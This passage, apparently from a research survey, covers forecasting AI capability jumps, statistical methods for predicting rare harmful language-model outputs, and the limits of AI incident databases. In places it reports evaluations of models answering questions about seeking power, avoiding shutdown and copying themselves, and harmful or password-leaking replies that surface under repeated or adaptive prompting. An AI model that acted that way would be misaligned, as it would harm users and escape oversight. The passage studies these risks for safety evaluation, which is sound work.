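| Basis of the rate | One metric, one year | One metric, ten years | Any of 100 metrics, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, only trends with a jump | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| AI Impacts, average of all trends | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
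| AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Sempere's big jumps, all technologies | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11% |
| One third of Sempere's big jumps | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |

Someone who follows 100 AI benchmarks should therefore not be very surprised by a jump on one of them, even if a jump on a benchmark chosen beforehand would be remarkable. Real metrics are correlated, as the pyramid's three height records were, which lowers the figures in the last column.

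The estimated chance of a jump also depends on whether the rate is per record or per year. In AI Impacts' data, 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had 17 new records between March 2023 and June 2026. The chance of at least one such jump in that time is 21% at a rate of 1.4% per record, but 0.3% at a rate of 0.1% per year. The historical data don't show which rate is the better guide for a field that produces several records a year.

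A decade of progress also means something different in AI than in shipbuilding. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, even a ten-year jump would be 140 points, seven times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. GPT-4's step of 7.2 points, the largest so far, equaled little more than a year of progress at the older pace of 6 points a year. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its two AI cases, chess ratings and image recognition, but a ten-year threshold could miss almost any jump that AI forecasters worry about.

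Sempere's estimate for AI was higher than the general rate, with a 30% chance that AI would ever have a large robust jump and, if so, a chance of about 2% a year. Sempere based this adjustment on forecasting experience and said it was not principled.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on continuity

As part of a long dispute, the AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether such rates apply to AI at all. Christiano expects mostly continuous progress wherever many people are trying hard to improve something. He argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to make than the final one, so somebody will make it first. If that version is almost as useful, it will have changed the world before the better one arrives.

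Christiano's test for this is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects that it will, but has put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year one at about 30%.

Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that the precursors must have a proportionate effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but in his account the prototypes were not just slower versions of it. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, added only a little to existing AI techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

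Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a technological civilisation, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects the systems to reach intermediate levels of usefulness before high ones. Yudkowsky thinks the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very general ability, whatever the designer was aiming for. He considers the history of bridges and explosives irrelevant to whether this will happen with AI.

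The historical data give Christiano some support because jumps were concentrated in features that were not a product's main purpose, as he would expect. The six trends that came closest to measuring a product's main purpose had two jumps between them, neither large. But six is a small sample. Even if 39% of all such trends contained a large jump, a sample of six would contain none about 5% of the time.

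Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to reconcile with a simple rule that effort prevents jumps. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and its bombs were roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight. But the effort had also risen abruptly, and AI Impacts found no clear improvement in the cost of a given explosive effect. The case fits Yudkowsky's view when measured by energy per unit of weight and is compatible with Christiano's when measured by cost.

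Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance that a field has a big jump at some point in its history. He argued that the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human level is 5% or less, because that prediction is much narrower and many people already work on AI. He added that nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, which gave people a reason to expect a jump, and that he knew of nothing comparable in AI. Yudkowsky would dispute the last point, since he thinks general intelligence differs in kind from what current systems do.

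Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet when they discussed one in 2021. Yudkowsky also expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run, so their forecasts for ordinary benchmarks would hardly differ. The historical record shows that technologies sometimes jump, but it contains no evidence that large jumps are routine in what people most want to improve. A random sample of trends, with a measure of the effort behind each, would test Christiano's premise much better, but it would not test Yudkowsky's, which concerns a threshold in general intelligence that ships, bridges and bombs did not have to cross.

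## Experiments that forecast a model's worst behaviour from small tests

Researchers can forecast a language model's worst behaviour from a small set of prompts, then run a much larger set to check the forecast. This is closer to an experiment than studying how often progress jumped in aviation or explosives, because nobody can rerun that history.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented the method that later work builds on. The team, mostly at Anthropic, was concerned that a model could pass every safety test and still do something dangerous soon after release, because users send billions of prompts a day.

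### The Gumbel-tail method

A single reply shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. The elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour, is more informative because it measures how close the prompt came to causing a failure even when none occurred. A prompt with a p of one in 10,000 will nearly always look safe in a single test, as will one with a p of one in a trillion, but the first is far more likely to cause a failure.

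Jones and colleagues convert each p into an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Their forecast then takes four steps:

1. Score the m test prompts and keep the ten highest scores.
2. Pair each of those scores, s, with the share of test prompts that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 scores, this is about one in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = a × s + b, to the ten points by least squares.
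4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in the deployment. The forecast score is −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a p of at least one in a million and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. The last two rows of the table extend the line through these two points.

| Share of prompts | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability p |
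|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by two thirds. Extrapolating the logarithm of p in a straight line would instead multiply p by 100 each time, giving forecasts of 0.01, 1 and then 100, which is impossible for a probability. The score avoids this because every score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1.

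A straight line here means the scores have an exponential tail, so the shape parameter xi is zero. Fixing xi at zero removes the parameter that is hardest to estimate from a small sample, but the forecast will be wrong if the true value is different. The limit theorem for maxima also allows power-law tails and tails with an upper limit, so it can't justify the choice. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy instead. When developers train a model for longer, the logarithm of its loss falls in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the computing power, and searching through more prompts for the most dangerous one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the straight line, but whether to trust it depends on the experiments.

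### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tuned only to be helpful, write 100,000 prompts that tried to elicit the answer. After removing prompts that already contained the key word, they measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. To save computation, they mostly used the probability that the model would produce one specified sentence, which takes a single calculation, instead of sampling thousands of replies.

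The forecasts used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and were compared with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest p missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a baseline that fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the lognormal forecast 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

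The lognormal fit uses every score, so it mostly reflects ordinary prompts. Enlarging the test from 100 prompts to 1,000 hardly improved its forecasts. The larger test cut the average error of the Gumbel-tail forecast from 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, presumably because the ten highest scores out of 1,000 lie further into the tail than the ten highest out of 100.

In the paper, forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time across all combinations of test size and deployment size, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The second case was favourable because the test was almost as large as any used in the paper. The 86% figure also rests on fewer forecasts, since 100,000 prompts allow only one split of that size.

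Although 72% of forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. The absolute errors were small, below 0.02 on average, because a model seldom produces any one exact sentence.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5, and the chance that a deployment produces at least one bad reply when the model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even when p is small for every prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a p of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%.

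They repeated some of the tests on a different kind of behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a business uses to set up a model for its own use). The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
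| Dangerous questions: highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous questions: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous questions: chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple choice: highest p | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice: share of system prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors in the fourth row are tiny partly because the task is easier. With only two options, p is often large already, and it cannot rise above 1. A developer would need a forecast when no system prompt in the test had pushed p above 0.5, and in those cases the error tripled to 0.19.

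A specified sentence is a poor proxy for a dangerous answer, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore estimated p for each prompt as the share of 100 to 500 sampled replies that contained the key word. The forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment would be no worse than the test. When p stayed below 0.5 in the test but rose above it in the deployment, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time. These deployments contained at most 10,000 prompts.

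Each deployment was at most about a thousand times as large as its test. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The worked example suggests that this is too optimistic for at least some quantities. The line in the table implies that one prompt in 2.4 billion has a p above 0.5. If the measured p for the top 0.1% had been twice as high, the answer would be one in 150 million, and if it had been half as high, one in 97 billion. A twofold error in one measurement can therefore raise the forecast number of such prompts about 16-fold or lower it about 40-fold.

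### Harmful answers that appear only on repetition

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for a more efficient way to measure p for harmful answers in general. They first showed how much testing only one reply per request can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark to five models, 10,000 times each, without using tricks to get round the models' refusals. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

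| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one reply each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the single reply, the models always chose the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on the single-reply measure but ended ten percentage points apart, so ranking models by single replies can miss differences in the tail.

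Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if a model never misbehaved. The 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, since one in about 50,000 answers would be enough to produce the whole figure. If the judge's error rate was the same for every model, false alarms could not explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

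Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt in a large test is impractical, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of a harmful answer of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers of closed models don't have.

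Because the estimates took less compute, the researchers could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more persuasive. The paraphrases often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4 about spreading prejudice, the estimated p rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 0.19 for the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of a typical paraphrase, but users also phrase the same request in many ways.

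This sensitivity makes it hard to decide what counts as a representative test. A developer who tests 1,000 requests with one wording each may learn little about the most dangerous wording of any of them. A forecaster also learns less from 25 paraphrases of one request than from 25 unrelated prompts, because the paraphrases share a subject.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions closely matched the results. But this was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the prediction used the observed distribution of p without modelling the tail. Because the split was random, nearly every request also had paraphrases in both sets, so the experiment did not test whether the predictions extend to new subjects. The paper suggests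 using these estimates to replace the specified sentences in the Gumbel-tail method, which may be a more promising use.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of prompt

Better measurements of p would not remove all the error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out mathematically where the rest comes from. They compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high:

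error = noise + curvature − missing kinds + remainder

The noise term exists even when the tail is perfectly straight. The highest of 1,000 test scores might really be a one-in-300 score or a one-in-5,000 score, but the method always plots it at about one in 1,000. Apart from its scale, this term has the same distribution for every model. With ten scores, it makes the forecast too high on average. For a test of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891, the average forecast on a straight tail would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high about two thirds of the time.

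Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes this bias, but a large random error remains. If the line in the worked example were exactly right and the deployment contained 20,000 prompts, the forecast p would be 0.004. With the noise that remains after the correction, an error of one standard deviation in either direction would put the actual highest p at about 0.0002 or 0.03. Part of this error comes from luck in the deployment itself, which no forecaster could remove.

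A straight-line forecast of the maximum score tends to be too low when the scores have a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, and too high when the tail is lighter. The error is small for tails of exponential type, but not for power laws or for tails with an upper limit.

The last source of error is a kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of them, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The line fitted to the test results would describe the ordinary prompts correctly but greatly underestimate the worst case. As with any extrapolation, refining the fit can't help if the ordinary prompts contain no information about the rare kind.

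The three sources need different remedies. Testing more prompts reduces the chance of missing a rare kind and lets an analyst use more of the highest scores, which reduces noise. Using more scores from the same test also reduces noise, but it includes less extreme prompts and can make curvature worse.

### Forecasts on real users' prompts

Both of these papers relied mainly on prompts written by a program or on benchmark questions. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the Gumbel-tail method on messages from real users, using 85,601 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. All the prompts came from conversations that the dataset marks as toxic. The behaviour they tested for was starting a reply with an offensive word, which is easy to measure but is weak evidence about serious harm.

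The experiments covered eleven models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter version had the smallest shortfall and the 27-billion-parameter version the largest.

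These figures come from a severe version of the test. Each forecast used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up almost a quarter of the data and were barely a tail. Using each model's worst deployment size also makes the shortfalls look larger than they would at a size fixed in advance.

In other experiments on WildChat, with tests of 5,000 prompts and deployments of 50,000, the forecasts were instead too high on average for four of the five measures, including reply length and a toxicity rating. For the measure based on offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some scores flatten out near an upper limit, beyond the range the test prompts reach, though their checks were too noisy to confirm it. A developer therefore can't assume that the Gumbel-tail forecast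 errs on the side of caution.

### Training models to be easier to forecast

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large deployment. They extend the line from the test to predict the deployment's highest scores, then adjust the model to shrink the gap between the predicted and actual scores.

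A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the bad behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main experiments therefore blocked any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a prompt's risk.

In one of these experiments, a small language model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. An automated search for text that would make the model reveal the password produced 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would include none of these 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 would usually include at least one. Training cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, which makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and training cut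 the squared error 14-fold.

Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk of every prompt, cut the squared error of the forecasts less than sixfold in the password game. In the grid world, training directly for better performance cut it 15-fold, as much as the new method did. Training for predictability therefore has a clear advantage only in the password game, unless the forecasts are also statistically corrected afterwards. With that correction, it cut the error in the grid world 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for performance training.

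Much of the improvement can come from pushing all the scores down and closer together, which shrinks every error without making the tail straighter. In a harder version of the password game, the main method cut the squared error 185-fold, but when Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to roughly their original spread, the error was about five times as large as before training. The trained model's worst case is still easier to forecast, but achieving this required a large change to the model, which a developer may not want.

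A gentler form of training kept the model close to its original behaviour and cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, making the typical error 1.8 times smaller, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The WildChat result is the best guide to what the approach can currently do with real prompts. In earlier attempts on WildChat with the main method, the models could no longer answer normally and mostly produced asterisks.

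All this training used the same rare kinds of prompt that later appeared in the evaluation. It can make a model more predictable on dangers the developer has already thought of, but these experiments give no evidence about kinds of prompt absent from the training.

### Why the conditions are unusually good

Extreme value theory (EVT) suits these experiments much better than it suits capability records. A tester can collect 100,000 observations from one model and knows exactly how they were drawn, whereas a forecaster working with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had 17 improvements to study, all from a changing industry. Every prompt yields a measurement, even if it causes no failure. Most importantly, researchers can compare hundreds of forecasts with what happened and estimate how wrong the next one is likely to be.

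Testers can also avoid some of the extrapolation by working towards the tail in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) keep the prompts that produce the most severe behaviour, generate variations that produce behaviour at least as severe, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach the top 0.1%. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of reaching the final level of severity. The method needs no access to a model's internal workings. With as few as 200 replies, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.

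That probability applies to artificial prompts, which Eshra and colleagues construct from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. The estimates varied greatly with the method used to generate the prompts. The researchers present the results as a common standard for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

OpenAI has worked on making test prompts realistic. Its deployment simulation replays past conversations with a new model before release. The company analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 when GPT-5.4 came out, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was correct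 54% of the time.

Simulation alone cannot measure the rarest behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 12% chance of appearing in a sample of 1.3 million. The two approaches could be combined by using replayed conversations as realistic prompts and a tail model to extrapolate from the results. Testing that combination would be more informative than another round of forecasts on synthetic prompts.

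### Changed users, attackers and consequences

Past conversations become less representative as people find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source, so their error rates do not include the effect of such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum measured this effect in the password game by using only the mildest family of prompts for the test and the other families for deployment. The squared error of the original model's forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8, so the typical error roughly doubled, from 1.8 orders of magnitude to 3.7.

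Standard comparisons of the two groups of prompts might not reveal the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different maxima. In a deployment of a billion prompts, two prompts of a new kind would barely affect any average but could easily determine the worst case.

A developer who can put an upper bound on the difference between testers and users can adjust the forecast for it. If users are at most ten times as likely as testers to send a prompt above any given level of risk, it is enough to run the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this would raise the forecast for 10,000 prompts from 0.002 to 0.017. The adjustment does not correct the forecast's other errors, and the developer still has to justify the factor of ten.

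Nobody has a good way to choose that factor for attackers, because they don't draw prompts at random. They study each refusal, keep what nearly worked and share what succeeds, so a thousand attempts by a skilled attacker may reach further into the tail than a billion ordinary messages. Jones and colleagues excluded such adaptive attackers from their experiments. They discuss searching directly for the worst prompt as an alternative, but a search can find prompts so unusual that no user would send them, and can miss dangerous ones.

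The forecasts also cover only the model's replies. The experiments counted specified sentences, key words, multiple-choice answers, offensive words and verdicts from a judge. They did not measure whether a reply would have given anyone a new ability to cause harm, whether that person would have used it, or how many people would have suffered. In the threshold method, a good forecast of this kind could help estimate how often dangerous outputs occur, but estimating the distribution of the resulting losses requires data on actual harm.

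## What AI incident databases can and cannot say about severity

The AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's incident monitor are public collections of harms from AI. Together they hold thousands of events, far more than the 50 observations that Clauset and colleagues suggest for a power-law fit. But they were designed to describe and classify harms, and fitting the tail of a severity distribution requires a measure of how large each harm was.

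### How the databases choose what to record

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020. Its editors accept alleged harms and "near harms" to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). They keep a separate category, "issues", for problems that have not yet led to an event.

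Each entry collects public reports, mostly from the news media, about one event. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with one to 58 reports per incident. The guidelines do not strictly define harm and require only a "plausible argument" that it occurred. The people who submit the most reports are current or former editors, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a few people look for.

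One entry can cover a single small event or many harms. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud partly because of an algorithm, counts as one incident. A US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents also counts as one, as does a delivery robot's crash into a bus shelter in Chicago.

The MIT tracker uses the same events. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database, sorts the incidents into categories and rates how severe the harm was.

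The OECD monitor finds events by automatically searching news in many languages. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which harm was only plausible, and an AI system writes the explanation for each label. In September 2026 the OECD listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

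### Why the counts are rising

The AI Incident Database had 149 incidents for 2023, according to Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*. Stanford HAI gives 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual total therefore grew 2.4-fold in two years. It can be broken into three factors:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. If use grew by 56% a year, that growth would explain the whole increase in incidents without any change in how dangerous AI is.

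Evidence on harms per use of AI is limited. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

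The share of harms that editors record can change quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Atherton, one of the database's editors, noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and then worked backwards through the local press. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

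Many events in the same list were added late. Only 56 of the 148 date from those three months, while 53 date from before 2026. Of those 53, 41 are from 2025, enough to raise that year's count of 362 by 11%. At a US government workshop in May 2026, the database's founder called for "nowcasting" measures, which estimate the current total before late reports arrive (McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

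Williams and Scurrell consider the counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. If every harm had the same chance of being recorded, this underreporting would lower the count but not change the tail's alpha.

Large harms are more newsworthy than small ones, however, and this does change alpha. If the true alpha is 1.5 and the chance that a harm enters the database is proportional to the square root of its size, the recorded harms will have an alpha of 1, so the tail will look heavier than it is. The distortion stops only at sizes where nearly every harm is recorded.

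The kinds of harm have changed too. MIT reports that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of recorded incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. It also reports that the share involving fraud and targeted manipulation grew every year from 2021 to 2025. A single tail fitted to all years would combine today's scams with older failures of quite different systems, so it would be hard to justify as a forecast of either.

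### A forecast of the counts

In November 2025 a hackathon team used the AI Incident Database to forecast annual incident totals up to 2030. They fitted a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, with a change of trend in 2021 and extra weight on recent years. To test the model, they forecast each year from 2022 to 2024 using only earlier data.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Forecast error |
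|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 (later 233) | −5% (later −12%) |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | −17% |
| 2026 | 438 | Incomplete | |
| 2030 | 1,902 | | |

The model's average error in the three test years was 15.7 incidents, against 26.4 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. The extrapolation was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. The model's forecasts were too low in all three years, and so was its forecast for 2025.

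The team's 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents. They adjusted the width of their intervals until all three test years fell inside, so the backtest is not independent evidence that the intervals are reliable.

The baseline is also inconsistent. The text describes the 2030 interval as a sixfold to elevenfold increase from 215 incidents in 2025, but 215 is the team's own figure for 2024, and their table lists 302 for 2025. The increase would be fourfold to eightfold from 302, or 3.5-fold to sevenfold from the 362 later recorded.

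It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 for 2026. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, going by the numbers in Atherton's 2025 roundup, and 108 from November to January, according to the next one. It then added 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. Its *Large language model developers* page has since listed an Incident 1783, so the editors have assigned at least 422 incident numbers since the end of January. That is close to the forecast, but many of these entries describe events from earlier years, and editors will still be adding events from 2026 long after the year ends.

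Even a perfect forecast of the number of incidents would not be enough to predict how severe the worst one will be. Suppose incidents rise from 362 to 1,902 a year and their sizes all come from the same power law. The largest incident would then typically be about five times as big if alpha is 1, and 2.3 times as big if alpha is 2. But if the extra entries are small cases that editors used to miss, the largest incident would be no bigger.

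### How the severity ratings work

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker rates severity in two steps. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms. It then rates the severity of those harms from the list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

The ratings run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*. Each incident originally had ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy, and the tracker now covers 13. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy is as bad as a 4 for physical harm, so an analyst cannot pool the ratings into one measure of severity.

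Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had severity ratings that differed from a human's by one or two points. In a later pilot, reported in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on all ten kinds of harm. Their weighted kappa was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. That supports using models to save labour, but the experts' own agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. Kappa can be low because nearly all the ratings are the same, so the experts may have agreed more often than this kappa would imply.

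Errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1, ten were rated 5, and up to 322 had some other rating. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 3% of a group of 322 incidents, it would produce about ten false 5s, as many as the total number of 5s in the data.

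Language models could also put too few incidents in the top category, because, as MIT notes, they sometimes cluster their ratings in a narrow band of the scale.

### Why the ratings cannot give a tail exponent

The ratings rank harms, but the tail exponent, alpha, depends on the ratios between their sizes. Squaring every financial loss in the database would halve alpha without changing the order of the losses, so every incident could keep its rating. The same ratings are therefore compatible with any value of alpha.

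The alpha estimated from the financial ratings depends on how much larger a loss must be to get a 5 than a 2. At most 332 incidents are rated 2 or higher, and ten are rated 5, a ratio of about 33. If the smallest loss rated 5 is ten times the smallest rated 2, a power law through these two points has an alpha of 1.5. If it is 100 times as large, alpha is 0.76, and if it is 1,000 times as large, alpha is 0.51.

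The tracker's scale includes some quantifiable criteria. If these set exact dollar boundaries, an analyst could estimate alpha from the number of incidents in each category. But the top category has no upper boundary, so the counts would not show the sizes of the largest losses, on which the fit mostly depends.

Suppose each of the ten losses rated 5 was 1.5 times the minimum for that rating. The usual maximum likelihood formula, applied to the actual amounts, would give an alpha of 2.5. If one of the ten were instead 1,000 times the minimum, the estimate would be 0.95. The database would show both sets of losses as ten 5s.

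Giudici and colleagues accept that the ratings only rank incidents, and they do not try to fit a tail. They use two kinds of measure. The first, AIH, comes from *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025). It rises as more incidents receive high ratings. It amounts to a rescaled average of the ratings and equals 0.25 if every incident is rated 1.

For direct harm, AIH is highest for malicious content, at 0.359, which corresponds to an average rating of about 1.65. For environmental harm it is 0.2499, so almost every incident is rated 1.

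The second kind of measure is a Gini index, a statistic better known for measuring income inequality. Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each of five severity levels for direct, indirect and inferred harm, then use the index to measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across those levels. Environmental harm has the highest index, followed by infrastructure, property and physical harm. They suggest that these categories may deserve closer examination, but warn that a high value does not mean the harm is more severe.

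Environmental harm leads the ranking because its ratings barely vary across the database. Its main index is 0.4612, and the index would be 0.4619 if all incidents had the same rating. The AIH figure shows that nearly all of its ratings are at the bottom of the scale. A regulator who used the ranking to set priorities would therefore start with the kind of harm that these incidents caused least.

### What a tail fit would need

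None of these analyses fits a tail to deaths or money lost. To do that, an analyst would first have to choose a unit of harm and decide what counts as one event. Eight of the 148 titles in Atherton's list include a sum of money, from about $2,000 to $75 million. The largest sum, which makes up about 97% of the total, is the proceeds of scam networks that reportedly used the same platform, so it combines the losses of many victims.

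Five of the eight sums are above $100,000. Fitting a power law to those five gives an alpha of 0.40. Leaving out the scam networks raises alpha to 0.67 and lowers the estimated chance that a loss above $100,000 exceeds $10 million from 16% to 5%. Sums that happened to appear in headlines are not a sound basis for any forecast, but the example shows that one decision about what to count can change the estimate threefold.

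The MIT data include fields for the number of people involved, which would be a better starting point than the ratings. But Paeth and colleagues explain that the number of people harmed is often unavailable and sometimes impossible to determine.

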